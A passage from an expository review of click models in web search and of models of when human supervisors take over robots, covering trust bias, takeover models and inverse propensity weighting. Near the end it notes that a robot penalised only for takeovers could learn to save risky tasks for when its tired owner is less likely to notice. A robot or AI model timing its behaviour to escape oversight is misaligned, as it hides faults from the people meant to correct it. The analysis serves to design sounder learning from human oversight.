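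Taken literally, the cascade model is still wrong. The students in the eye-tracking study had looked at the second result before clicking on the first in 57 per cent of cases. The model also allows only one click per search. When Chapelle and Zhang tested it, they had to discard every search with no clicks or more than one.

### Examination that depends on earlier clicks

Chapelle and Zhang's own model keeps the downward reading but lets the user click several times or give up. It works as follows:

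1. The user examines the first result.
2. A user who examines a result clicks on it with probability *a*, which measures how attractive it looks on the results page.
3. A user who clicks finds the page behind the link satisfying with probability *s*. A satisfied user stops.
4. A user who is not yet satisfied moves on to the next result with probability γ, and otherwise gives up.

The user therefore examines the next result with probability γ after skipping a result, and γ(1 − *s*) after clicking one. A result's overall relevance is *a* × *s*, so a page with a promising title and poor content scores low even if it draws many clicks. If γ and *s* both equal one, the model becomes the cascade model.

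Chapelle and Zhang fitted the model to 58 million British searches. They then predicted how often users would click on a result at the top of the page, using only searches in which it had appeared lower down. Their model made smaller errors than the position-based and cascade models. It worked best with a γ of 0.9. For www.myspace.com, the model predicted a click rate of 95 per cent at the top, and the true rate was 97 per cent.

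### What each model infers from a missing click

The differences matter most for results that nobody clicked. For A, B and C, the table below gives the chance that the user would have clicked the result if they had looked at it, given that they did not click it. For Chapelle and Zhang's model, the table uses the relevance figures as *a*, with γ = 0.9 and, for B, *s* = 0.5.

| Missing click | Before the search | Position-based | Cascade | Chapelle and Zhang |
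|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, above the only click, on C | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| B, between clicks on A and C | 0.40 | 0.21 | Impossible | 0 |
| C, below the last click, on B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C, on a page with no clicks | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.27 |

Under the position-based model, a missing click always lowers a result's estimated relevance by an amount that depends on its rank, regardless of clicks elsewhere on the page. Under the cascade model, a missing click above a click is a rejection, while one below it carries no information because the user had already left. If the user clicked on nothing, the cascade model implies that they read and rejected every result on the page.

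Chapelle and Zhang's model treats a missing click above or between other clicks as a rejection, since the user must have passed the result on the way down. Below the last click, the user may have seen the result and rejected it, or may have left before reaching it, either satisfied or giving up. On a page without clicks, nothing had satisfied the user, so they are more likely to have reached the result, and the missing click is stronger evidence against it.

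Guo and colleagues calculate how a missing click becomes weaker evidence further down the page. Their model initially treats every degree of relevance as equally likely. If users move on 80 per cent of the time after skipping a result, the formula implies that a user who clicked on nothing certainly saw the first result but had only a 28 per cent chance of reaching an irrelevant result in third place. For an irrelevant result in fifth place the chance is 5 per cent, so a missing click there is almost worthless as evidence.

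The eye-tracking study offers some independent support for treating a missing click as a judgement when the user clicked a result lower down. Joachims and colleagues assumed that users preferred each result they clicked to the ones they had skipped above it, and compared these preferences with those of human judges. The inferred preferences matched the judges' 81 per cent of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 90 per cent of the time. However, this supports only a relative judgement, since a user may skip a fairly good result because the next one looks better.

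### When a click says something about the user

All three models assume that a result is equally relevant to everyone who types the same query. *User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu and colleagues, 2010) shows that this is wrong for advertisements in search results. Some people who search for "Canon S90" want to buy the camera that day, and others only want to read about it. A click on one advertisement suggests that the user is a buyer, so the other advertisements are probably relevant too. A model with constant relevance would attribute a second click to the user having examined more of the page.

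To separate the two explanations, Srikant and colleagues looked only at advertisements above a later click, because the user had almost certainly examined them. If relevance were constant, users should click on these advertisements equally often whether or not they had also clicked higher up the page. But users who had clicked higher up clicked on them 2.69 times as often, after adjusting for each advertisement's expected relevance. They tested only advertisements, though they suspect a similar effect in ordinary results.

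They also found that one model can predict clicks better than another and still estimate relevance worse. This weakens the usual argument for a click model, which is that it predicts clicks on new searches. Engineers use click models to estimate examination and relevance, but very different combinations of the two can produce the same clicks.

Chapelle and Zhang compared their relevance estimates with the judgements of professional editors. The two disagreed on about 20 per cent of the pairs of results that both covered. Some disagreements were about what relevance means. For the query "adobe", editors would favour the company's home page, but most users clicked on the link to its Acrobat Reader software.

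Click models also have difficulty with rare queries. In their later work on ranking, Joachims and colleagues point out that a click model usually needs many instances of the same query to estimate relevance reliably, which is unrealistic for a search through one person's files. They use the click model only to estimate how likely the user was to see each result, and then weight each click accordingly.

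### Trust bias

The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first, so examination can't explain the difference. The first result might have been better. To check, Joachims and colleagues asked judges to compare the two, then considered the searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of them.

Students clicked on the first result in 19 of the 20 searches where the judges preferred it, but clicked on the second in only 2 of the 7 where the judges preferred that one. The difference is statistically significant, though the numbers are small. The group that saw the top two results swapped showed the same pattern, choosing the top result in 10 of the 17 searches where the judges preferred the one below it. Joachims and colleagues call this *trust bias*, meaning that users click on a high result partly because the search engine ranked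 it high.

Trust bias breaks the examination hypothesis, because position now affects what users do after they have looked. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, use a model that separates real relevance from perceived relevance:

P(click) = P(examined) × [ε⁺ × P(relevant) + ε⁻ × (1 − P(relevant))]

Here ε⁺ is the chance that a user who examines a relevant result perceives it as relevant, and ε⁻ is the same chance for an irrelevant result. Both depend on rank, and trust raises ε⁻ near the top of the page.

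Suppose that users always click a result they examine and find useful (ε⁺ is one at every rank). Suppose also that trust leads half the users who examine A and have no use for it to click anyway, while nobody makes this mistake with C. Then 65 per cent of the people who examine A click it (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), compared with 60 per cent for C. Even someone who knew who had examined each result would rank A above C on these click rates, although C is useful to more people. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that reweighting clicks cannot in general remove this error, so their correction also subtracts the clicks that trust adds.

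Users' standards for clicking also depend on what else is available. Joachims and colleagues found that students with the reversed list clicked on less relevant results. Judges ranked the results on each page from most to least relevant, with 1 as the best. The average rank of a clicked result was 3.27 for these students, compared with 2.67 in the other two groups. A click may therefore mean only that the result was the best of a poor selection.

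### Good abandonment and AI summaries

None of these models allows for good abandonment, in which the results page itself meets the user's need. Chapelle and Zhang's model explicitly rules it out by allowing only users who click to become satisfied. They suggest changing this in future work.

Li, Tokuda and a colleague estimated how common good abandonment might be by sampling Google queries from autumn 2008 that users had followed with neither a click nor another query within 24 hours. They judged from each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. On computers, the answer was yes or maybe for 32 per cent of abandoned queries in the United States, 23 per cent in China and 19 per cent in Japan. On mobile phones, the figures were 55, 50 and 32 per cent.

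These are upper bounds, because the researchers couldn't ask the users whether they were satisfied. They found that Google's result pages clearly or possibly answered about 56 per cent of the answerable queries on computers and 70 per cent of those on phones. A search for one dollar in pounds returned the exchange rate, while a search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport returned no answer, but both left the same record.

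AI-written summaries now answer many more questions on the results page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025, about 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one, which could mean that more of them had their answer or that more gave up.

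The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them for 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more but only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words, so users who saw summaries were asking for different things from users who didn't. Pew Research Center also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and Google's response may have changed since the original searches.

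Even so, a click model fitted to pages without summaries would probably give misleading results on pages with them. If a result's click rate fell from 15 to 8 per cent while the model's examination probabilities stayed the same, the result's estimated relevance would fall by almost half, although the result had not changed. Engineers could refit the examination probabilities and attribute the drop to users looking less, but that would still not account for users who read the results and no longer needed to click. The meaning of a missing click depends on the page, so engineers have to recheck their click model whenever the interface changes.

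A model of human takeovers would similarly need to separate whether the supervisor noticed the robot's behaviour in time, whether they found it unacceptable, and whether they thought taking over was worthwhile.

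## Models of when a supervisor takes over

A *takeover model* gives the probability that a supervisor takes over, given what the robot is doing. Like a click model, it would let engineers work backwards from a log to infer what the absence of a takeover implies. Nobody appears to have adapted a click model for this purpose, but several groups have built their own takeover models, or general models of human feedback that include takeovers as a special case. These models differ mainly in how they explain why a supervisor who could have reacted didn't.

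### Silence as part of a teaching strategy

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, started from dog training. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably made a mistake. With a trainer who only scolds, no response would mean that the dog did well. Engineers often code praise as +1, punishment as −1 and no response as 0, which gives no response the same value with both kinds of trainer. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a learning algorithm should use a zero. Zero is better than −1, so perhaps the learner should keep the action, but another action might have earned +1.

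Their model covers one action at a time. The trainer judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was correct stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises the learner. A trainer who thinks it was incorrect stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes. The probability of no feedback is therefore

- after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
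- after an incorrect action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The two μ parameters describe the trainer's strategy. Suppose one action in five is incorrect and ε is 0.05, which is between the averages of 0.034 and 0.085 that Loftin and colleagues estimated in different studies.

| Strategy | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after an incorrect action | Chance that the action was incorrect, given silence |
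|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 61% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 4% |

When the supervisor does not take over, the chance of a mistake triples under one strategy and falls nearly to zero under the other. If the two μ values are equal, the lack of a takeover gives no information about mistakes, and the chance stays at 20 per cent.

To see which training strategies people use, Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. Of 227 sessions by 105 people, 125 were reward-focused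 (frequent responses only to correct actions), 93 were balanced (frequent responses to both), 6 were punishment-focused (frequent responses only to incorrect actions) and 3 were inactive (frequent responses to neither). Some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, which probably raised the share of reward-focused sessions. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk mostly used the balanced strategy. When the picture on the screen was a robot, 188 of their sessions were balanced, 21 reward-focused, 4 inactive and none punishment-focused.

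A supervisor who can only take over cannot praise the robot, so μ⁺ is one regardless of the supervisor's preference. The supervisor's strategy is therefore punishment-focused if they take over after more than half of the faults, and inactive otherwise. Silence is then evidence that the behaviour was acceptable, provided that the supervisor judges correctly more often than not, and the strength of that evidence depends on μ⁻. If ε is zero, the chance that a behaviour was unacceptable despite silence is *u*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *ue*), the same formula as before, with 1 − μ⁻ in place of *e*. If μ⁻ is 0.1, silence lowers a 20 per cent chance of a fault to about 2 per cent, but if μ⁻ is 0.9, it lowers it only to about 18 per cent. Engineers can't tell which kind of supervisor they have from the number of takeovers alone, because a good robot with an inactive supervisor and a better robot with a punishment-focused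 one can both produce very few.

The dog study is also weak evidence about supervisors. People who were free to choose almost never relied on punishment alone, so it isn't clear how consistently they would use it when the controls leave them no alternative. The model's μ⁻ also combines every reason for letting a fault pass, including not having seen it. This hardly mattered for trainers with one rat to watch every two seconds.

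An algorithm can sometimes infer a trainer's strategy from the feedback. Loftin and colleagues compared two algorithms that start with every direction equally likely for each rat position and update these probabilities after each response or silence. The first, SABL, needs the μ values in advance. The second, I-SABL, averages over all possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the feedback so far. If praise has already shown that the dog should run left for a certain rat position, I-SABL can check how often the trainer stayed silent when the dog ran left. In a study with mostly experienced dog trainers, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for SABL, which was set to assume a balanced strategy and therefore to ignore silence. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports simulations in which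 I-SABL's advantage grew as the trainer's two μ values moved apart.

So silence is useful evidence when the trainer is attentive and has a steady strategy. But I-SABL gets much of its initial evidence from praise, which takeovers don't provide. For a robot, demonstrations or the outcome of the task would probably have to show which behaviours were right before anyone could estimate μ⁻.

### Expectation and effort

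MILE, by Korkmaz and Bıyık, models in more detail why a supervisor does not take over. It compares the action the supervisor would take with the action the supervisor expects from the robot. It uses the expected action because a supervisor usually has to decide whether to take over before the robot moves. Korkmaz and Bıyık call this expectation the supervisor's *mental model* of the robot.

Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the long-term value of action *a* in situation *s*. Higher is better here, whereas EIL's *Q* was a cost. If the supervisor would take action *a*ₕ, then

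P(takeover) = Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*ₕ) − *expected Q of the robot's action* − *c*)

The expected value is an average over the actions the supervisor thinks the robot might take, and *c* is the effort of taking over. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.84 and −1 becomes 0.16. A rule of this form is a *probit* model.

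Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a glass towards an open cupboard door. The owner's own next movement would be worth 2, the owner expects the robot's to be worth 0.5, and *c* is 1. Subtracting both 0.5 and *c* from 2 leaves 0.5, which gives a 69 per cent chance of a takeover. If the owner's hands are in dough and *c* rises to 2.5, the chance falls to 16 per cent. If *c* is still 1 but the robot has done this well all week, the owner may expect a movement worth 1.8, and the chance is 21 per cent even if the robot then hits the door. Under this model, an owner's silence during a fault can therefore mean either that stepping in was too much trouble or that the owner expected the robot to do better.

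The full model also allows for a supervisor who doesn't always choose the best action, by making the probability of each action rise exponentially with its value. A difference in value then equals a difference in the logarithms of the supervisor's action probabilities, so the algorithm doesn't need *Q*. It trains one neural network as the robot's policy, which stands in for the supervisor's, and another as the mental model. One part of the loss compares the predicted chance of a takeover with what happened at every step, and the other makes the policy imitate the corrections. The supervisor's silence therefore counts as evidence whose strength varies from step to step, and the robot's own action doesn't automatically become an example to copy.

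Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a simulated lunar lander and three simulated arm tasks. Trained on 15 episodes or fewer, it matched or beat HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression, Sirius and RLIF on all four. But the simulated supervisors followed MILE's own rule for when to take over, so these tests favoured MILE, just as EIL's simulations favoured EIL. MILE did not have this advantage in a test on a real arm, where a person supervised the arm as it tried to push an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a wooden box. MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three episodes each, while the imitation methods improved little.

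Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the same arm, to check whether the model predicts real takeovers. People were in control for 30 to 40 per cent of the time. MILE predicted takeovers better than a rule that always predicts no takeover, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. Each participant had just watched three sample runs and had no other task, so the result supports the probit rule for people who are paying attention and have recently seen what the robot does. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model assumes the supervisor has an accurate mental model of the robot, and that it uses only the current situation, which leaves out a supervisor who waits to see whether the robot recovers.

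MILE has no separate term for inattention, and the effort cost *c* can't replace one. Suppose the owner in the first example looks at the robot only half the time. The chance of a takeover falls from 69 to about 35 per cent, which an engineer could reproduce by raising *c* from 1 to 1.9. If the robot is then about to drop the glass, so that the difference in value is 5 instead of 1.5, the model with *c* at 1.9 gives a 99.9 per cent chance of a takeover. The real chance is 50 per cent, because the owner is still looking only half the time. An engineer who trusted the model would treat the lack of a takeover as near proof that the robot had not been about to drop anything. Any probit rule has this problem, because Φ approaches one as the fault gets worse, while the real chance of a takeover can't exceed the fraction of the time the owner is looking.

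In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned *c* so that takeovers filled less than 30 per cent of the time, so it doesn't measure effort in practice either. The values ranged from 3 for the lander to 150 for pressing a button.

### Letting the robot continue as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice among options, which the person makes more or less rationally. With an emergency stop, the person can press the button or do nothing. To compare the two, Jeon and colleagues translate each into a path for the robot. Pressing the button means the path so far, followed by standing still. Doing nothing means the path the robot was going to take anyway. If *r* is the reward that the person assigns to a whole path, then

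P(silence) = exp(*βr*(continue)) / [exp(*βr*(continue)) + exp(*βr*(stop))]

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β at 1 and continuing worth 2 more than stopping, the person stays silent 88 per cent of the time. As β grows, silence comes to mean simply that continuing was at least as good as stopping.

This is a weaker conclusion than EIL draws, since EIL's good-enough region requires the behaviour to be acceptable in itself. An owner might let a robot keep stacking plates badly because the alternative is a robot stopped at the sink. For a robot with only a stop button, the weaker reading seems right. If the owner can also guide the arm, the options have to include the corrections the owner could have made, and silence is then more informative. The choice between kinds of takeover, which Jeon and colleagues call a *meta-choice*, is also informative, because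 someone who hits the stop button has decided against guiding the arm.

Engineers who use this formula have to decide how often the supervisor chooses. If the robot acts ten times a second and the supervisor makes a new choice each time, an 88 per cent chance of not stopping the robot at each step leaves a 28 per cent chance of getting through one second without a stop. Real supervisors don't behave like this, so each choice has to cover a longer stretch of behaviour.

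A more serious difficulty, which Jeon and colleagues warn about, is that the robot may assume the wrong set of options, because nobody observes an implicit set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

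Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of wrong assumption about which options a person had, using simulated people who demonstrated paths across small grids containing lava. They measured *regret*, here the reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong options. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so many of the errors did no harm. The average regret was about zero when the robot assumed extra options but the person still had the best one. It was 0.23 when the best option was one that only the robot thought the person had, and 2.06 when the person also had options that the robot didn't know about. A few extreme cases produced most of the 2.06, including some in which the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

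An owner who is reading a message while the robot carries a glass towards the cupboard door can only let it continue, but the robot assumes that the owner could also have stopped it. Nominally this is the middle case, which has an average regret of 0.23. Freedman and colleagues argue that the middle case can't produce a complete reversal, but their argument requires the person to have at least two options, so that whatever they choose beats something else on the robot's list. Here the owner has only one, so the robot infers that they prefer continuing to stopping when the reverse is true, just as in the extreme cases. Freedman and colleagues studied demonstrations, not takeovers, so nobody has measured how much damage this does. Their tentative advice to assume too many options rather than too few doesn't help here, because the robot's mistake is to assume that the owner could always have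 stopped it.

A better approach might be for the robot to treat the options as uncertain. If the supervisor has both options with probability *e* and otherwise can only let the robot continue, then

P(takeover) = *e* × P(stop, given both options)

This has the same form as the examination hypothesis, with *e* as the chance of examination. MILE's probit rule could be multiplied by the same factor, capping the predicted chance of a takeover at *e*. None of the takeover models discussed here includes it. Adding *e* makes the model harder to estimate, because a supervisor who rarely looks and one who dislikes getting up may produce equally few takeovers. They would differ mainly over severe faults, such as a falling glass, which would get the reluctant supervisor up but go unseen by the inattentive one. Severe faults might therefore help tell the two apart, much as showing the same search result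 at several positions helps separate examination from relevance, if the robot makes enough of them and somebody can recognise them afterwards.

### Takeovers that follow a stall

Korkmaz and Bıyık's rule depends on the situation at a single moment. *Q-OIL*, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, compared that kind of assumption with records of what people did. Eight participants familiar with operating robots remotely supervised a simulated arm as it learned three pick-and-place or assembly tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and used it to estimate how good each action was and how close each situation was to success.

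People tended to take over after progress, measured by the estimated value of the situation, had levelled off or dropped over several steps. This held for every participant and every task. The quality of the robot's current action barely differed between moments when people took over and moments when they didn't.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple takeover model. If the value of the situation has changed by less than a threshold δ over the last *k* steps, the supervisor takes over with probability α, and otherwise with probability β (unrelated to Jeon and colleagues' β). The fitted values were *k* = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. Because the threshold is negative, a takeover becomes more likely when the robot has lost ground, not when it has merely stalled. The two probabilities are also fairly close. If the robot is losing ground one time in five, silence lowers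 the chance that it is losing ground from 20 to about 14 per cent, a much smaller drop than most algorithms that learn from silence assume.

The researchers tested the model on takeovers they had not used to fit it. *Precision* is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and *recall* is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

| Takeover model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
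| Progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress was the best predictor, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. Most of what determines exactly when a supervisor takes over remains unexplained.

The pattern has other possible explanations. A supervisor who reacts to one bad action a few steps late would also take over after a drop in value, when the robot's current action looked harmless. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the instructions told them to do so, that may have produced part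 of the result. The simulated tasks also contained nothing fragile or dangerous. People might react faster to a single bad movement near a glass, as Korkmaz and Bıyık's example of the glass and plastic jars suggests.

If the finding holds for household robots, a supervisor not taking over is weaker evidence that the robot acted safely, even when the supervisor is watching. A robot that swings a glass within a finger's width of the tap is still making progress towards the shelf, so an owner who mainly watches for progress might see the near miss and do nothing.

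The choice of takeover model also affects which learning algorithm looks best in simulation. Four people supervised six algorithms on two of the tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success, then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The progress model gave the same ranking as the real supervisors, a rank correlation of 1.0. Random takeovers and takeovers based on the quality of the current action matched it less closely. The action-based model made HG-DAgger look better than it did with real supervisors, and random takeovers did the same for a method that simply adds the person's steps to the data for reinforcement learning. A perfect match among six algorithms is unlikely to be luck, but two of the six were versions of Q-OIL, and matching the order doesn't mean matching the success rates.

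The people's corrections were poor by the standard of the reference policy. After an average corrective action, the task would take 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. This may be partly because people used a different method, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

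Q-OIL, the learning algorithm, therefore uses takeovers as hints about what to try. Each step under human control earns a small bonus on top of the reward for finishing the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would spread this bonus back to the steps before the takeover and so reward the robot for getting into trouble. To prevent this, the algorithm keeps two estimates of value. One includes the bonus and guides the policy. The other covers only the task, and both estimates use it to value what follows the current step. On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of other methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. On a two-armed task of putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, it succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, while the best of the other methods never succeeded. The algorithm gives no label to steps without a takeover,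 which count only through their effect on the task.

| Model | What makes a takeover likelier | Why a noticed fault may still draw silence | Separate term for not looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching strategy | The action is wrong | The trainer's habits (μ⁻) | No |
| MILE | The supervisor's own action would be much better than the one they expect | Effort (*c*), or too high an expectation | No |
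| Reward-rational choice | Stopping is better than continuing | Imperfect choice (β) | No |
| Progress model | The robot has lost ground over nine steps | Chance (1 − α) | No |

### Reactions that change with the robot and the supervisor

Each of these models has fixed parameters, but the same person may react differently to the same behaviour at different times. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this in an experiment with Mechanical Turk workers, who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain squares. They rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, others an alright dog that took a detour, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People who had seen the bad dog rated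 the first step of that detour 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 among those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good one.

People compare an action with what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value of the actions the current policy would take. As a learner adopts a good action, its advantage shrinks to zero and the praise fades. They note that trainers do give less feedback over time, although tiredness could also explain this. Jeon and colleagues similarly interpret punishment as a sign that the robot did worse than the person expected.

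These participants had to rate every step, so the experiment doesn't show when people would take over. It does suggest that expectations can have opposite effects. In MILE, a supervisor who expects little of the robot takes over sooner. Under policy-dependent feedback, someone who expects little may be pleased with a clumsy movement and not take over. A kitchen robot in its first week might draw more takeovers because the owner doesn't trust it, or fewer because the owner's standards are low. Engineers therefore can't assume that the lack of a takeover means the same in the first week as in the sixth month. Trainers can also change strategy within a session. In 10 of the 144 sessions of one study by Loftin and colleagues, the trainer began by mostly giving rewards and later punished mistakes as well, perhaps because mistakes had become rare enough to single out.

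Supervisors also differ in how early they step in. Jiang and colleagues divided the 27 people who watched their simulated tunnel robot into 11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 experts. The researchers had built a failure into each tunnel and counted the robot as needing help once it had been stuck there for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, often at the first sign of a stall or a nearby wall, while the others waited until closer to the failure. If the robot has stood still for eight seconds and nobody has taken over, an expert may well be giving it time, but a novice who was watching would probably have acted already.

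The novices' takeovers were also weaker evidence of a fault. After an expert or intermediate took over, the robot explored more of the tunnel than it would have alone, but after a novice took over there was no significant difference. In the strategy model, novices had a higher ε. Confidence ratings wouldn't have identified the novices, because among the 19 supervisors who gave ratings, novices rated their confidence 7.0 out of 10, close to the experts' 6.8, while intermediates gave 4.2.

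These differences are rough estimates, because the study had only five experts and allowed one takeover per tunnel. The tunnel also affected timing more than expertise did. Still, the differences make it risky to fit one set of parameters to all participants and tasks, as Teegavarapu and colleagues did. A pooled model would predict that experts step in sooner than they do, so a robot using it would treat some of their waiting as approval.

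## Weighting feedback by the chance that it was observed

Once engineers know how likely users were to examine each result, they can correct the click counts. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each click by this probability, called the result's propensity, so a click on a rarely examined result counts for more. If three in ten users look at the third result, each click on it counts as 3.33 clicks. The extra 2.33 are the clicks that would have come from the other users if they had looked.

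### The derivation for clicks

Joachims and colleagues use this weighting to judge a new ranking from clicks on an old one. They score a ranking by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower score is better. For one user, let *r*(*y*) be one if result *y* is relevant and zero otherwise, let *o*(*y*) be one if the user examined it and zero otherwise, and let θ(*y*) be the propensity, the chance that *o*(*y*) is one. The true score of the new ranking is

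score = sum over all results of rank(*y*) × *r*(*y*)

Engineers can't calculate this, because the log doesn't reveal *r*(*y*) for results the user never examined. They can calculate a sum over the clicked results:

estimate = sum over clicked results of rank(*y*) / θ(*y*)

In the simplest click model, the user clicks exactly when *o*(*y*) and *r*(*y*) are both one. The estimate is therefore equal to

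sum over all results of *o*(*y*) × *r*(*y*) × rank(*y*) / θ(*y*)

The only random quantity here is *o*(*y*), and its average is θ(*y*). Averaging the estimate therefore replaces *o*(*y*) in the numerator with θ(*y*), which cancels the θ(*y*) in the denominator and leaves the true score. This makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that it may be too high or too low for any one log, but its errors average out to zero. The user's looks at different results don't need to be independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

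In the earlier example, results A, B and C drew 300, 240 and 180 clicks from 1,000 users, with propensities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3. Using raw clicks, the existing order (A, B, C) scores 1.32 per user and the reverse order scores 1.56. Lower scores are better, so the existing order looks better. Dividing each click count by its propensity gives 300, 400 and 600. The scores then become 2.9 for the existing order and 2.3 for the reverse, which are the true values and show that the reverse order is better.

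The proof fails if a relevant result has no chance of being examined. If nobody scrolls as far as C, it gets no clicks, and no weight can turn zero clicks into 600. Irrelevant results can have no chance of being examined without breaking the proof, because they add nothing to the true score. The propensity must also depend only on things engineers can record, such as rank.

The estimate doesn't require labels for unclicked results. Whether the user missed a result or rejected it, *o*(*y*) × *r*(*y*) is zero and the result adds nothing, so engineers don't have to decide which happened. This works because the score counts only relevant results. Joachims and colleagues use this approach to train a ranking algorithm to score each clicked result above every other candidate for the same query, and they multiply the penalty for failing by 1/θ. Those other candidates include unclicked results, but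 the method never labels them irrelevant.

In a test on simulated clicks, the tenth result had a 10 per cent chance of being examined, and about a third of all clicks went to irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted algorithm approached the performance of one trained on complete human ratings. The unweighted algorithm hardly improved, because more data doesn't remove a bias. The weighted algorithm also beat a hand-tuned ranking in a live test on a search engine for scientific articles.

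All of this assumes that θ is known. Engineers have to obtain it separately, and Hager and colleagues cite a proof that they can determine it from clicks only if enough documents have moved between positions to link all the positions.

### Early and late takeovers

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot watches closely at the start of each evening and is tired by the end. Over some weeks, the robot logs 1,000 early stretches of behaviour and 1,000 late ones, and 10 per cent of the stretches are unacceptable at both times. The owner notices an unacceptable stretch with probability 0.9 early and 0.3 late, and always takes over after noticing one. For now, suppose the owner never interrupts acceptable behaviour.

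| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable stretches | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of noticing (θ) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Takeovers | 90 | 30 |
| Takeovers divided by θ | 100 | 100 |
| Silent stretches | 910 | 970 |
| Unacceptable among the silent | 10 (1.1%) | 70 (7.2%) |

An engineer who counted takeovers would conclude that the robot's fault rate falls by two thirds over an evening. Weighting gives the correct figure of 100 for both times.

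From the weighted count, the engineer can work out that about 70 of the 970 silent late stretches were unacceptable, but not which 70. This rate is enough to decide whether the robot is fit to work unsupervised, but not to remove bad examples from a training set.

A learning algorithm that counts only takeovers, such as RLIF by Luo and colleagues, could use the weights directly. RLIF gives a penalty of 1 for each takeover, so in the example an unacceptable stretch brings an average penalty of 0.9 early in the evening and 0.3 late. A robot that can choose the order of its tasks would therefore learn to leave the risky ones until the owner is tired. Dividing each penalty by θ makes the average 1 at both times. Silent steps keep their reward of 0 and, like unclicked results, need no further label.

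Weighting can't add information that the takeovers don't contain. Pronovost and colleagues show that learning to avoid takeovers confines the robot to a set of policies whose size depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, only the best policy remains, but if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one situation, many policies remain, including some that never do the task. Dividing by θ doesn't shrink the set, because a policy that never draws a takeover, such as the spacecraft's policy of never landing, has a penalty of zero whatever the weights.

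The example also assumes that the owner is equally likely to notice every late fault. Suppose instead that half the late faults are loud, such as a clatter of plates, and half are quiet, such as a hairline crack, and that the owner notices 50 per cent of the loud ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones. The owner still takes over 30 times, 25 for loud faults and 5 for quiet ones. Dividing by the average propensity of 0.3 still gives a total of 100, but splits it into 83 loud and 17 quiet. A robot trained with those weights would mostly learn to be quieter. Joachims and colleagues rule out this confounding by requiring propensities to depend only on recorded information. A microphone could fix this by recording which faults were loud. But if the owner never notices quiet faults, their propensity is zero and no weighting can recover them.

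### A loss in which silence still counts as approval

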